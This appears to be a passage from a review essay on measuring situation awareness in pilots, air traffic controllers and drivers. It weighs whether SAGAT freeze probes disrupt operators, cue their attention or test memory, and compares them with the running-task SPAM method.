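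Several experiments fit the theory. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) interrupted people for up to a minute during a computer task (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*). People took longer to resume the task after interruptions that were longer or demanded more thought. The two factors also interacted, as expected if people can keep rehearsing what they were about to do during an easy interruption. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) found that people who had eight seconds' notice of an interruption resumed faster than people who had none (*Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task*).

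Even very short interruptions can also cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a task with a fixed sequence of steps and nothing on the screen showing which step came next. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. Other kinds of error didn't increase. A SAGAT stop can last more than 25 times as long as the 4.4-second interruptions, and it is designed to come without warning.

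Endsley replies that SAGAT isn't an ordinary interruption, because its questions are about the task. Taking a phone call forces someone to think about something else, while answering questions about nearby aircraft, fuel and altitude keeps the situation active in a pilot's mind. The theory gives this some support. If the questions lead the pilot in the example to recall her intention ten more times during the two-minute stop, its activation at the end is 0.56 instead of −0.13, slightly higher than after a 30-second stop spent thinking about other things.

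A freeze should also do less harm for two more reasons. The simulated world stands still, so the operator has nothing to catch up on, and the displays look the same when they return. The enemy aircraft is still on the radar, where it can remind the pilot what she was going to do about it. The people in the 2014 experiment had no such reminder.

But Endsley's reply works better for knowledge of the situation than for intentions, which SAGAT queries seldom cover. A controller who has just told one aircraft to climb and means to turn another may spend two minutes recalling call signs and altitudes, then forget the turn. The queries at each stop are selected at random, so none of them may concern the second aircraft. The risk of forgetting is probably greatest in jobs where people carry out long procedures from memory, and smaller in a dogfight, where a glance at the display usually shows what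 needs doing.

If the questions protect performance by keeping the situation in operators' minds, they give operators help that the normal job wouldn't. A stop could then disrupt people while the questions help them, and the two effects might roughly cancel out. To tell these effects apart, an experiment needs at least three groups: one that works without interruption, one that stops and answers questions about the situation, and one that stops for the same time but does something unrelated. Endsley's fighter experiment had no stops without questions. McGowan and Banbury later looked for both effects in a test of how well drivers anticipate hazards.

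### Why some reviews still call SAGAT intrusive

Moens and colleagues found that published reviews disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive, and they think this is probably because reviewers mean different things by "intrusive". Some mean that stopping the task worsens performance or increases workload, which is the question Endsley's experiments and the 11 studies address. Others mean that stopping the task and asking questions may alter situation awareness itself. Others mean that nobody can stop the work when lives depend on it.

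A surgeon can't leave a patient for two minutes to answer questions, and Endsley agrees that this is a real limitation of the method. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, gives the need for freezes as a reason to look for measures based on brain activity. She once suggested that a researcher could question one pilot in flight while another took over the controls, but she urged extreme caution and doubted that this would suit every kind of work. In 1993, Sheehy and colleagues avoided the problem for a nuclear control room by filming a situation as it unfolded, then showing the recording to people who hadn't seen it and freezing the tape to ask questions. This doesn't disturb the real work, but it measures what viewers understand, and Endsley noted that nobody knew how far their awareness would differ from that of people doing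 the job.

Some participants find freezes disruptive even in a simulator where the freezes do no measurable harm. This could still be a practical problem, because experienced professionals who dislike a test may not take it seriously or agree to come back. One construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, the opposite of what Endsley's review would suggest. Because "intrusive" is used in so many senses, calling a method "intrusive" or "not intrusive" is of little use unless researchers also say what they measured.

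Moens and colleagues say it is still unknown whether stops change awareness itself. Steady performance doesn't show that awareness is unchanged, because the two are only loosely related. A pilot might know the enemy's position better after a freeze and still fly no differently. One test would be to stop the simulator early for a random half of the operators, let everyone continue, and then stop it for all of them at the same later moment. If the operators who had been stopped early gave better or worse answers than the others at the later stop, the early stop must have changed what they knew.

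## Do the questions tell people what to watch?

A controller who has just answered three questions about aircraft speeds has learned that somebody considers speeds important, and she may check them more often when the traffic starts moving again. This is cueing, the part of a measurement's effect that comes from the content of the questions. It can happen even if the pause itself does no harm, and it can make an operator look better informed than she would normally be.

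People can learn what to watch from a single badly worded query. A pilot asked "How far away is the aircraft above you?" learns that there is an aircraft above her, which "List every aircraft within five miles" would not reveal. Even with better wording, after several stops people will have a fair idea of what kinds of question to expect.

Attention is limited, so people who watch one item more closely may watch others less. Say a pilot looks at her instruments 40 times a minute, and four of those glances go to the fuel gauge. If questions about fuel lead her to check it eight times instead, the other instruments get 32 glances rather than 36. The researchers won't detect any resulting loss of awareness unless they also ask about the instruments she now checks less.

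Endsley's method selects queries at random from a full set, so operators have no reason to favor fuel over altitude. But people who are good at a job don't normally spread their attention evenly, and the Atlanta controllers seemed to stop tracking less important aircraft when they were busy. A test that asks about every aircraft equally often and marks every blank as wrong gives controllers a reason to keep track of them all. Telling operators to treat the queries as secondary should help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

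### Relevant and irrelevant questions

McGowan and Banbury (2004) tried to separate the effect of the questions from that of the interruption. They adapted a hazard perception test for drivers, in which people watch film of a road and respond when they see a hazard developing. These responses show how well people anticipate hazards, so the researchers could measure performance without asking about it. The clips lasted 20 to 25 seconds and the interruptions 10 seconds. Questions relevant to the driving situation improved anticipation, while irrelevant questions harmed it.

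The relevant and irrelevant questions interrupted people for the same length of time, so the difference must come from what people were asked to think about. If an interruption lowers performance by I and a helpful cue raises it by C, a relevant question changes performance by C − I and an irrelevant one by −I. An experiment that only compares ordinary freezes with no freezes measures C − I, which can be close to zero even when both effects are large. *Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness*, a thesis that used the same kind of driving test, found that the two effects appeared to cancel out. This is one possible reason Endsley's fighter pilots shot down about as many aircraft with freezes as without.

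In the thesis, people also answered questions while the film kept running. Warning them that a question was coming did not reduce the harm to anticipation. But in the experiment by Trafton and colleagues, eight seconds' notice helped people resume an interrupted task. Perhaps notice helps by letting people rehearse their next step, which is less useful when the road will have changed by the time they look back.

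The subtraction above treats an irrelevant question as a pure interruption, which it probably isn't. In *The effects of brief visual interruption tasks on drivers' ability to resume* (2016), drivers lost sight of a hazard for two seconds. They were worse at anticipating it when they had a task to do during that time than when their view was simply blocked. An irrelevant question can therefore do harm both by taking time and by giving people something else to think about. The gap between relevant and irrelevant questions probably overstates how much relevant ones help. A pause with nothing to do would be a better baseline.

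Endsley objects that passively watching short clips doesn't resemble a SAGAT trial. The interruption was 40 to 50% as long as the clip, but three two-minute stops in a 15-minute trial, which Endsley considers safe, also add up to 40%. The more important difference is that a SAGAT operator has had several minutes to build up a picture of the situation before the first stop, and has been flying the aircraft or directing the traffic herself. She also knows the job. A fighter pilot already knows that enemy aircraft matter, whereas someone watching unfamiliar film may learn from the first relevant question what the test is about. The thesis describes the helpful effect similarly, as revealing the rationale of the task.

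So the objection is a good reason to expect less cueing in a SAGAT study with experienced operators. It is a weaker defense of studies that use students or other beginners, who may still be working out what to look at. It also doesn't account for the result, since people who got relevant and irrelevant questions faced the same artificial conditions. One advantage of the short clips is that they measure performance within seconds of the interruption, when any effect should be strongest, rather than over a whole mission.

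Some evidence from a more realistic task points the other way. Bacon and Strybel (2012) questioned student air traffic controllers while simulated traffic kept moving. Changing the type of question did not affect how quickly the students detected abnormal events, or how many losses of separation resulted, according to a summary in *Online Tools of Situation Awareness*, from California State University, Long Beach. This is reassuring, especially as the participants were students. But it is another finding of no difference, so it can rule out only effects the experiment was large enough to detect.

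A SAGAT study could test for cueing directly. Half of the operators would get a question about fuel at every stop. The other half would get no fuel questions until the last stop, when everyone would answer the same full set. If the first group knew more about fuel and less about everything else, the fuel questions would have shifted attention to fuel from other things. If it knew more about fuel and just as much about the rest, they would have increased attention overall. The researchers would need to ask enough other questions to detect a small loss spread over many items.

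### What questions do in other research

Psychologists use "reactivity" to mean changes in people that result from measuring them. One well-studied example is the question-behavior effect, in which asking people whether they will do something changes how likely they are to do it. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) combined 104 studies in which some people answered a question about a behavior, such as voting or exercising, and a control group did not. The average correlation between being asked and doing the behavior was 0.137 (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.158). If half of the people in a study did the behavior, this correlation would mean that about 57% of those who were asked did it, compared with 43% of those who weren't.

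Wood, Conner, Miles and colleagues (2016) analyzed 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, so the two analyses agree closely on the size of the effect, but they agree less on its cause. Spangenberg's group found most support for explanations in which people try to act consistently with their answers or with their idea of how they should behave. Wood's group found little support for one of these explanations, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions don't match.

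The effect also varies a lot between studies, and Spangenberg and colleagues estimate that 92% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Questions that asked people to predict their own behavior had a larger effect (0.183) than questions about what they intended to do (0.115). The effect was 0.191 when people could act immediately and 0.119 after more than six months, but differences between delays were not statistically significant overall. Questions usually push people toward what they think they ought to do, such as voting more and cheating less, although a few studies found that asking people about skipping class led them to skip more.

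These figures don't transfer directly to SAGAT, because most of its queries are about the situation ("What is your altitude?") and not about what the person will do ("Will you vote?"). The effect is more relevant to a query such as "Which aircraft will you turn next?" A controller who has just named an aircraft may be more likely to turn it, and her answer would then look like a better prediction than it was.

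Research on questions that people answer in the middle of a task is closer to a freeze probe. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews three kinds of measure: thinking aloud, judging how well one has learned something, and rating one's confidence in an answer. It cites a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) of 94 studies of thinking aloud. People who only said what was on their minds performed no differently from people who worked in silence, but those who also had to give explanations performed better.

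The usual explanation for this result is that a question changes performance when it makes people attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. If that is right, asking a controller for an altitude she is already tracking should make little difference. Asking which pairs of aircraft have lost separation may lead her to make a comparison she hadn't made, and she will still know the result when the traffic resumes. Level 2 and Level 3 queries would then carry more risk of cueing than Level 1 queries, and they are the ones researchers most want answered. But the rule has exceptions. In one experiment, older adults who merely thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a reasoning test.

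Studies of learning examine more closely whether questions add attention or just move it. Participants study pairs of words and rate how likely they are to remember each pair. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning* (Double, Birney and Walker, 2018) found that making these ratings slightly improved memory for related pairs and had no effect on memory for unrelated ones. But in five experiments that Double and Birney describe, people who made ratings remembered fewer of the unrelated pairs when a list contained both kinds. This happened only when they could decide how long to study each pair, which suggests that they gave up on hard pairs to spend time on easy ones. Later work found mainly a gain for related pairs, so ratings don't always worsen memory for unrelated ones.

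An experiment on confidence ratings found a clearer trade-off. People who rated their confidence during a reasoning test solved more problems than people who didn't, but did worse on a surprise test of the rules behind the problems. Without the surprise test, the researchers would have seen only the benefit. The rules had been on the screen throughout, so nobody needed to memorize them, and the ratings seem to have made people concentrate on getting the next answer right.

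Confidence ratings can also help some people and hurt others. Among older adults who took a reasoning test, making ratings improved the scores of those who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't. The average was about the same as without ratings, so a comparison of averages would have suggested that the ratings were harmless. The wording mattered too. A similar pattern appeared when people rated how confident they were that two squares were the same color, which had nothing to do with the test, but not when the word "confident" was missing from the question. (Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that even an unrelated question can shift the internal states of a language model.)

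Questions can change the difference between two conditions, which may be the most awkward finding for anyone comparing two displays. Double and Birney cite an experiment in which people remembered words better when they were in very small print, but only if people did not have to judge their own learning. Something similar could happen in a cockpit. If one display makes fuel easy to see and the other hides it in a menu, pilots in normal work may rarely open the menu. Once they expect questions about fuel, they may open it regularly, and the two displays will seem more alike than they are. Running some trials without questions, as Endsley suggests, would show whether performance still differs between the displays, but not what the pilots knew in those trials, because finding that out requires asking them.

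### When to stop the simulation

The timing of a stop can also be a cue, which is the main reason Endsley wants stops to be random. Lau, Jamieson and Skraaning (2016) prefer to stop at moments that an expert judges important. They developed the Process Overview Measure, a set of queries for operators who monitor industrial processes, and wanted the questions to closely match what was happening in the plant. In a plant that runs steadily for long periods, often nothing will have changed when a random stop comes. Almost any operator can report that, so the answers are little help in identifying well-informed operators.

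The shorter an important event is, the less likely a random stop is to catch it. In a 30-minute trial with no freezes in the first five minutes and one critical event lasting two minutes, a random stop has a 2 in 25 (8%) chance of falling during the event. If 12 operators each work two such trials with three stops per trial, only about six of the 72 stops will fall during the event. An experimenter who deliberately places one stop per trial in the event gets 24. If each stop includes half of the queries, each query about the event gets about three answers under random timing and 12 under deliberate timing. Three answers are close to useless, and even 12 is well short of the 30 to 60 that Endsley recommends.

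With expert timing, however, the scores describe awareness only at the moments the expert picked, so they don't fairly represent the whole trial. People using a display could score well at those moments but lose attention during quiet periods, when they should be noticing the first signs of trouble. The expert also chooses with full knowledge of the scenario. The moment an alarm sounds may seem the obvious time to test, although a good operator would have become concerned five minutes earlier.

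Mixing in random stops weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. In the example above, if one stop in three is always placed in the event and the other two are random, the chance that the event is under way at any given stop is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.08), or about 39%, compared with 8% if all the stops are random. An operator who had worked out the schedule would have good reason to look for trouble after every restart.

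Lau and colleagues tested their measure in two experiments with full-scale plant simulators. It detected differences between conditions, and these agreed with other results from the same experiments. This is evidence that the measure works, but not that its timing is better than random, since SAGAT often detects differences with random stops too.

The choice should probably depend on what the researchers want to know. Random stops suit a general comparison of two displays, because they sample the whole task. To find out whether operators understand a particular event, researchers would do better to stop during that event and end the trial there, much as the FAA experiment asked its SAGAT queries only at the end of each scenario. The operators can't act on the cue once the trial is over. They could still learn to expect trouble near the end of later trials, so some trials should end at uneventful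 moments, or each operator should take part only once.

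## Do the answers show awareness or memory?

An air traffic controller has little reason to memorize an aircraft's speed when she can read it beside the aircraft on her screen. If the simulation freezes and the screen goes blank, she can't say what the speed was, and a SAGAT query about it counts against her even though she had full control of the traffic. Critics therefore suspect that SAGAT measures memory instead of awareness.

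The claim that freeze probes measure memory rather than awareness could mean several things. Operators may know the answers when the screen goes blank but forget them before they can write them down. People with good memories may score higher than equally aware people with poor ones. Or operators may rely on the display for things they could have memorized. Evidence against one of these possibilities doesn't count against the others.

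### Do answers fade during a freeze?

People quickly lose unfamiliar material that they can't rehearse. In 1959, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson had students remember three consonants while counting backward, and within 18 seconds they had forgotten most of them. A SAGAT stop can last two minutes. If pilots hold altitudes and fuel levels in memory in the same way, the answers they give late in a stop should be close to worthless.

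In the 1995 paper in which she also varied the number and length of stops, Endsley tested whether pilots' answers got worse with delay. After the simulator froze, pilots answered queries in random order, so each query came early on some occasions and late on others. She could then compare answers to the same query after different delays. With a fixed order, poor answers to the last query could mean either that pilots had forgotten or that the query was hard. Accuracy did not fall over about six minutes. She concluded that the technique "does not suffer from limitations of human memory".

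The experiment supports two-minute stops well, but the conclusion goes beyond the data. If pilots had forgotten a reading before they reached the first query, they would be as wrong after ten seconds as after six minutes. Guessing could also hide forgetting, since a guess at a typical airspeed doesn't get less accurate with time.

Endsley's explanation depends on what working memory is. She prefers the view that it is the currently active part of long-term memory, whereas many people picture a small, separate store that empties within seconds. *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots' Situation Awareness* (Çak, 2011) summarizes a model of this kind by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, in which some of what a person knows is active and a small part of that is in the focus of attention.

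On this view, a pilot has a mental model, built up over years, of how aircraft, fuel and enemies behave, and she remembers the current situation as details of that model rather than as 20 separate readings in a temporary store. She can therefore retrieve the details after the displays disappear, even if she has been thinking about something else. The Petersons' students had no such model to connect their consonants to. If Endsley is right, beginners should forget faster than experienced operators during a freeze because their mental models are less developed, but her result with pilots can't show whether they do.

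### Do people with better memories score higher?

Even if nobody forgets anything during the stop, people with better memories could still score higher on SAGAT. Endsley and Bolstad checked for this in 1994 with a set of 18 cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor tests, and found no relationship between memory and SAGAT scores. SAGAT scores did have a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a tracking task that tests hand-eye coordination. They reasoned that pilots who find the physical side of flying easy have more attention left for the situation.

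Only 21 people took part, which is too few to settle the question. With that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. The study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 between memory and SAGAT scores about three times in four, and a true correlation of 0.5 about a third of the time.

Jipp and Ackerman also found no link in a 2016 study of people working with automation. Endsley counts a 2011 study by Sulistyawati and colleagues as another failure to find a link, but Zhou and colleagues cite it as evidence that Level 1 awareness is closely related to spatial working memory. Both could be right if the link was limited to that level. Moens and colleagues report no support for a relationship between SAGAT and working memory, but they take this from Endsley's review.

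Other studies found strong links. Gugerty and Tirre (1995), in *Cognitive Correlates of Explicit and Implicit Measures of Situation Awareness*, tested young civilians in a driving simulator and measured their average error in recalling where the other cars were. In the first experiment, 34 people also took 59 ability tests. Their recall errors correlated −0.73 with a factor that combined general ability and working memory, so people who scored higher on this factor tended to make smaller errors. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.52 and −0.86. In a second experiment with 46 people, recall errors correlated −0.46 with working memory.

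Working memory also predicted driving performance that required no recall, which makes this result less damaging to a recall-based measure than it looks. In the first experiment, working memory correlated 0.60 with how well drivers detected hazards and 0.62 with how well they avoided cars in their blind spot. In a third experiment, which had no recall trials, it correlated 0.44 with hazard detection among 88 drivers. In the second experiment, however, the correlation was only 0.05. Gugerty and Tirre attributed this partly to less reliable scores, because they had halved the number of driving trials.

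People with good working memory may also be more aware drivers. If they are, even a perfect measure of awareness would correlate with memory tests, so the correlation alone can't show that a freeze measures memory rather than awareness. Zhou and colleagues cite a driving study by Johannsdottir and Herdman that supports this explanation, in which giving drivers extra things to remember made them worse at comprehending the traffic. The factor in the first experiment also covered much more than memory, so reasoning or speed of learning could account for some of the −0.73.

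A better test is to question the same people with the displays visible and with them hidden, as in a freeze. If memory matters only because aware people tend to have good memories, it should predict both sets of answers about equally well. If it matters because the displays are hidden, it should predict mainly the answers given during freezes.

Çak did roughly this for his doctoral thesis. Thirty-six pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flying hours, flew a simulated mission lasting over an hour. The weather worsened, the pilots had to turn back, and several instruments failed on the way. The simulator froze twice at preset points, and the pilots answered 13 multiple-choice questions on paper. They also answered eight spoken questions while flying, and Çak timed their replies. Afterwards they took a memory test in which they had to remember a series of letters while checking sums.

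Memory correlated 0.74 with the freeze scores and only 0.34 with the speed of answers given while flying. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Çak then predicted each score from memory, two tests of attention, and expertise, which he measured as each pilot's hours in that type of simulator. Only memory and expertise significantly predicted the freeze scores, and memory had more than twice the weight of expertise. Expertise and both attention tests predicted the scores for answers given while flying, but memory did not. Cak, Say and Mısırlısoy (2020) published the same pattern in *Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots' situation awareness* and reported that the two kinds of score were not correlated.

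This is the clearest evidence that hiding the displays makes memory more important. But the two cases also differed in other ways, since Çak scored accuracy in one and speed in the other, and asked different questions in each. He also went against Endsley's advice by using only two freezes and adding all 13 answers into a single score.

Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, avoided one of these problems by asking the same questions during freezes and while the task was running. Their participants took a simplified air traffic control test that the FAA used to select controllers, along with tests of intelligence, memory, personality and other traits. Scores on the cognitive tests correlated with freeze answers more often than with answers given during the task. After accounting for all the other tests, the researchers found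 that answers given during the task improved their predictions of performance. Freeze answers added nothing for two of the three performance measures and only 2% for the third.

The freeze answers may have mostly measured abilities that the other tests had already covered. Durso helped develop SPAM, the method that performed better here, but his result agrees with Çak's, even though the two studies used different tasks and scoring methods.

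Improving people's memory and then retesting them could show whether memory causes high SAGAT scores. Zhou and colleagues tried this with memory exercises, and scores rose. That result is hard to interpret, partly because the stops were preset and partly because the group that did the exercises also improved on a test of abstract reasoning. Better reasoning, rather than better memory, could explain the higher scores.

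### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies may have measured different kinds of memory. In a simple span test, people repeat a list of digits or letters. In a complex span test, such as the one Çak used, they remember the list while doing something else, so they must also control their attention. Flying a plane is more like the complex span test. SAGAT scores might therefore correlate with complex span but not with simple span, which would explain why one researcher found no link and another found a strong one.

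If complex span mostly reflects control of attention, Çak's correlation of 0.74 could mean that pilots who control their attention well take in more of the situation, so it doesn't show that SAGAT scores depend on storing facts. But then complex span should also predict answers given with the displays visible, and in Çak's study it predicted them much less well.

Özcan, Çakır and Say (2013) provide a more direct counterexample. They gave the same complex span test to simulator pilots and compared them with professionals. The simulator pilots' awareness was related to their expertise and to one of the attention measures, but not to working memory. They suspected the groups differed because simulator pilots practice in varied ways. The type of memory test can't be the whole explanation if the same test gives opposite results in two groups of pilots.

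Expertise may explain some of the rest. Chess masters can rebuild a position from a real game after a few seconds' look, but they do little better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random. Their advantage comes from recognizing familiar patterns. In Ericsson and Kintsch's 1995 theory, which Çak describes, such experts use long-term working memory. They store new information directly in long-term memory, with cues for finding it quickly, and so get around the limits of ordinary working memory.

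A novice pilot who sees the nose rising and the airspeed falling has two facts to remember, while an expert may remember only that the aircraft is approaching a stall and work out both facts from that. Memory capacity should therefore matter a lot to novices and less to experts. Research on pilots supports this. The best predictor of awareness among novices was their capacity for holding spatial information, whereas among experts it was their skill at storing meaningful combinations of flight information in long-term memory.

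This could explain why Endsley and Bolstad found no link among pilots while Gugerty and Tirre found a strong one among ordinary civilians. It doesn't fit the two studies that used the same complex span test, where the link appeared in the professionals but not in the simulator pilots. One possible reason is that Çak deliberately filled his scenario with rare events. Few pilots have had an airspeed indicator freeze during a second attempt at landing, so stored patterns may help them as little as they help a chess master with randomly placed pieces. To test this, researchers would have to give the same experts a routine flight and an unusual one and see whether memory matters more in the unusual one.

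If the theory is right, awareness and memory can't be fully separated in experts. The patterns that help a pilot understand what is happening also help her recall it, so a high score reflects both. When experts outscore beginners, researchers therefore can't assume that the whole gap is due to awareness. A beginner may have understood the situation quite well while the displays were visible but had no good way to remember it.

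Comparing two displays is safer if the same operators use both, because each operator has the same memory ability in both conditions. If different people use each display, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but in groups of six, one or two people with exceptional memories could easily change the result.

### Knowledge left on the display

Using the same operators doesn't help if the displays change how much people memorize. Suppose one radar screen always shows each aircraft's speed, while another shows it only when the controller opens a menu. She has no need to memorize speeds with the first screen, but she may memorize them with the second to avoid reopening the menu. If she does, she would recall more speeds in a freeze with the second screen, and that screen would score higher even though it made her work harder.

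No test of memory ability would reveal this problem, since the controller could have remembered the speeds if she had wanted to. Endsley's decay experiment doesn't address it either, because people can't forget something they never tried to retain. Çak's and Durso's results fit the idea that people depend on the display, but neither study shows how often operators choose to leave information there. One way to find out would be to vary only the effort needed to look something up and see whether freeze scores rise with it.

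Operators can miss information on their display, so critics go too far when they treat everything on it as known, or as good as known. Çak describes a fatal accident that shows this. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was coming in to land when a faulty altimeter system led the automatic throttle to cut engine power too early. The aircraft slowed until its wings no longer produced enough lift, and it crashed, killing nine people. The aircraft had instruments showing its airspeed and the angle of its nose, but the Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had failed to monitor them.

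If someone had asked those pilots for their airspeed, they could have looked at the indicator and answered correctly, and the question might even have saved them. Leaving the displays visible, the obvious remedy for the memory problem, can therefore give operators credit for information they would not otherwise have looked up. A freeze leads to the opposite error when a controller is marked wrong for not memorizing a speed she would have checked before using it.

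The practical question is whether the operator would have looked in time. For a steady value that she needs once an hour, knowing where to find it may be enough. If a value can become dangerous within seconds, she has to keep it in mind or at least check it regularly. Failing to recall that kind of value is much stronger evidence of poor awareness than failing to recall a steady one. Researchers could decide which kind each query covers during the task analysis, by asking experts how quickly an operator would need the information and what would prompt her to look.

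The objection is also weaker for Level 2 and Level 3 queries. A screen without a conflict warning doesn't show which aircraft are going to come too close. A controller who can't name them during a freeze may have forgotten, but she can't have been relying on the screen for that information. The memory objection is therefore stronger against a study that finds a difference only in answers about exact altitudes and speeds than against one that finds a difference in comprehension or projection.

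### How the wording of a query adds to the load

Researchers can also word a question so that answering it takes more memory than necessary. To answer "What is the altitude of Delta 482?", a controller has to know the altitude and also remember which aircraft is Delta 482. If she knows that the aircraft in the northeast corner is at 24,000 feet but mixes up two call signs, she may give the wrong answer, and the researcher will record that she didn't know the altitude.

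The loss can be large. Say a controller knows the altitudes of 80% of the aircraft and remembers 70% of the call signs. If the two are unrelated, she can answer the question for only 56% of the aircraft. If the researcher points to each aircraft's position on a map and asks for its altitude, she can answer for 80%. The map also suits how she works, since she has been viewing the aircraft as points in space rather than entries in a list.

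A controller uses call signs whenever she speaks to a pilot, so they are at least part of her job. But a submarine operator may track vessels by arbitrary contact numbers that don't indicate what each vessel is or what it is doing. To answer a question about "contact 14", he must first remember which vessel has that number. Researchers who need to know whether operators remember such labels can ask about them separately.

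Maps have a drawback too. If the researcher shows where the aircraft are, the controller learns of any she had missed. An empty map avoids this, but then the researcher can't ask about aircraft the controller leaves out. Suppose there are 12 aircraft and the controller marks only five, with the correct altitude for each. Her altitude score is 100% if the researcher counts only the aircraft she marked, and 42% if all 12 count. The percentage means little unless the researcher also reports how many aircraft the controller marked.

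At the last stop of a trial, when cueing no longer matters, the researcher could collect the participant's own map and then give her a complete one for the remaining questions. This would show separately which aircraft she had forgotten and which altitudes she didn't know.

Better wording will not entirely remove the influence of memory. One of Çak's example queries, "What is your heading?", needs no call sign or map because it concerns the pilot's own aircraft. If most of his queries were like that, labels can't explain much of the strong correlation he found between memory and freeze scores.

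## Is it better to ask while the task keeps running?

If hiding the displays makes a freeze probe depend on memory, the obvious alternative is to leave them on. Francis Durso, then a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues first tried this with chess. *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) describes their 1995 experiment, in which experts, intermediate players and novices watched games between computers and tried to predict captures. For some questions the game stopped and the pieces disappeared, while for others it continued with the pieces in view. Response times for correct answers with the pieces in view distinguished the three skill levels better than accuracy with the pieces hidden. This is a little surprising, because strong players remember real positions very well, which should have helped them when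 the pieces were hidden.

The team then developed the idea into SPAM.

### How SPAM works

A SPAM query starts with a prompt for the operator to confirm that she is ready. She can finish what she is doing before she accepts. She then gets the question, and the experimenter times her answer while the task continues and all the displays stay visible.

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, questioned 12 air traffic control instructors while the task kept running. The instructors averaged almost 19 years in the profession. The questions came over a telephone line at the controller's position, and the instructors knew that some calls would be from the researchers and the rest ordinary business. When an instructor picked up, the experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft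 was lower, and started the timer. On average the instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 seconds to answer.

*Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* (Strybel, Vu and colleagues, 2008) treats the wait before accepting a question as a measure of workload, because a busy operator will put the question off. It treats the time from question to answer as a measure of awareness. An operator who has the answer in her head replies quickly, and one who knows where to find it replies faster than one who has to search. SPAM questions also tend to be about comparisons ("Which aircraft is higher?") rather than exact values, because controllers seem to think about traffic in relative terms.

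An average answer time can't show which of these happened. Suppose it takes two seconds to answer from memory, four to read the answer from a known place and eight to search for it. A controller who averages four seconds may have known where to look every time. Or she may have remembered two answers out of three and searched for the third without knowing where to look, which is more worrying.

How quickly a controller answers also depends on habit. A careful controller may know the answer and still glance at the screen to confirm it. A careless one guesses at once and, if there are two options, is right half the time. If researchers time only the correct answers, the careless controller's lucky guesses will look like excellent awareness.

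The wait before accepting is even harder to interpret. In the experiment by Strybel's group, pilots who took longer to accept reported a heavier workload, but the correlation was only 0.32, so workload ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in waiting times. In the study of instructors, those who took longest to pick up the phone had noticed more of the mistakes researchers had planted in an earlier session. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present situation are more reluctant to turn away from it.

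With 12 people, this result could easily be due to chance, but a similar pattern appeared among submariners. In *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, experts working in a real submarine combat system took 20 seconds on average to accept a question, compared with about two seconds for students doing a laboratory version of the task. The experts who took longer to accept had a more accurate picture of the vessels around them, but their answering speed after accepting was unrelated to accuracy. A researcher who treated slow acceptance as a sign of overload might therefore misjudge the experts who were doing best.

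### Does awareness include knowing where to look?

SPAM's supporters have a deeper reason for leaving the displays on. Durso and colleagues point out that a controller doesn't need to memorize an aircraft's call sign as long as she can find it when she has to speak to the pilot. Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015) developed this idea into a theory in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*. They distinguish between information the operator stores in memory and information she leaves in the environment, provided she remembers where it is and can get it quickly. They object that Endsley's three-level model counts only the first kind as situation awareness.

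If they are right, hiding the displays during a freeze removes part of the awareness the experimenter wants to measure, and doesn't just make it harder to report. According to *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary from CHAAT, a research center at California State University, Long Beach, the theory also holds that operators remember a general scheme of which objects are around them and where, instead of a detailed copy of the scene. CHAAT presents this as an addition to Endsley's model, not a replacement.

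SAGAT pauses the task and hides the displays, while SPAM does neither. In 2012, Morgan, Chiappe and colleagues varied the two factors separately, which also allows a paused scenario with the displays visible and a running scenario with the displays hidden. Both factors affected awareness and workload. Hiding the displays was more intrusive than leaving them visible, and letting the scenario run was more intrusive than pausing it, though how intrusive depended on the question. When information was harder to get from the displays, people had more trouble with questions about specific aircraft than with questions about the scenario in general.

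The researchers took this as support for the situated view, and it does fit the idea that controllers remember the overall picture and leave the details on the screen. But a dozen aircraft have far more details than the traffic as a whole has general features, so ordinary forgetting could produce the same pattern. The experiment also counted fewer correct answers as part of what made a method intrusive. The two sides disagree about whether lower scores with the displays hidden mean the measurement disrupted what people knew or accurately showed it.

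If answering is harder while the scenario runs, as the finding about pausing suggests, some of what SPAM records as poor awareness may be the difficulty of doing both at once. Pausing with the displays visible would avoid that problem and the memory problem. But it would also give the operator time to study a still screen, so she might know more when the task resumed than when it stopped.

The situated view also has trouble with information that is easy to find but nobody is checking, such as the airspeed in the Turkish Airlines crash. The pilots knew where the indicator was but didn't realize they needed to look at it. The theory could count knowing when to look as part of awareness, but a SPAM question can't measure that, because the question prompts the operator to look.

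### Which method detects more differences?

Endsley's 2021 review scored these methods on sensitivity. SPAM received 64% of the possible points, other probes used during a running task received 73%, and SAGAT received 94%.

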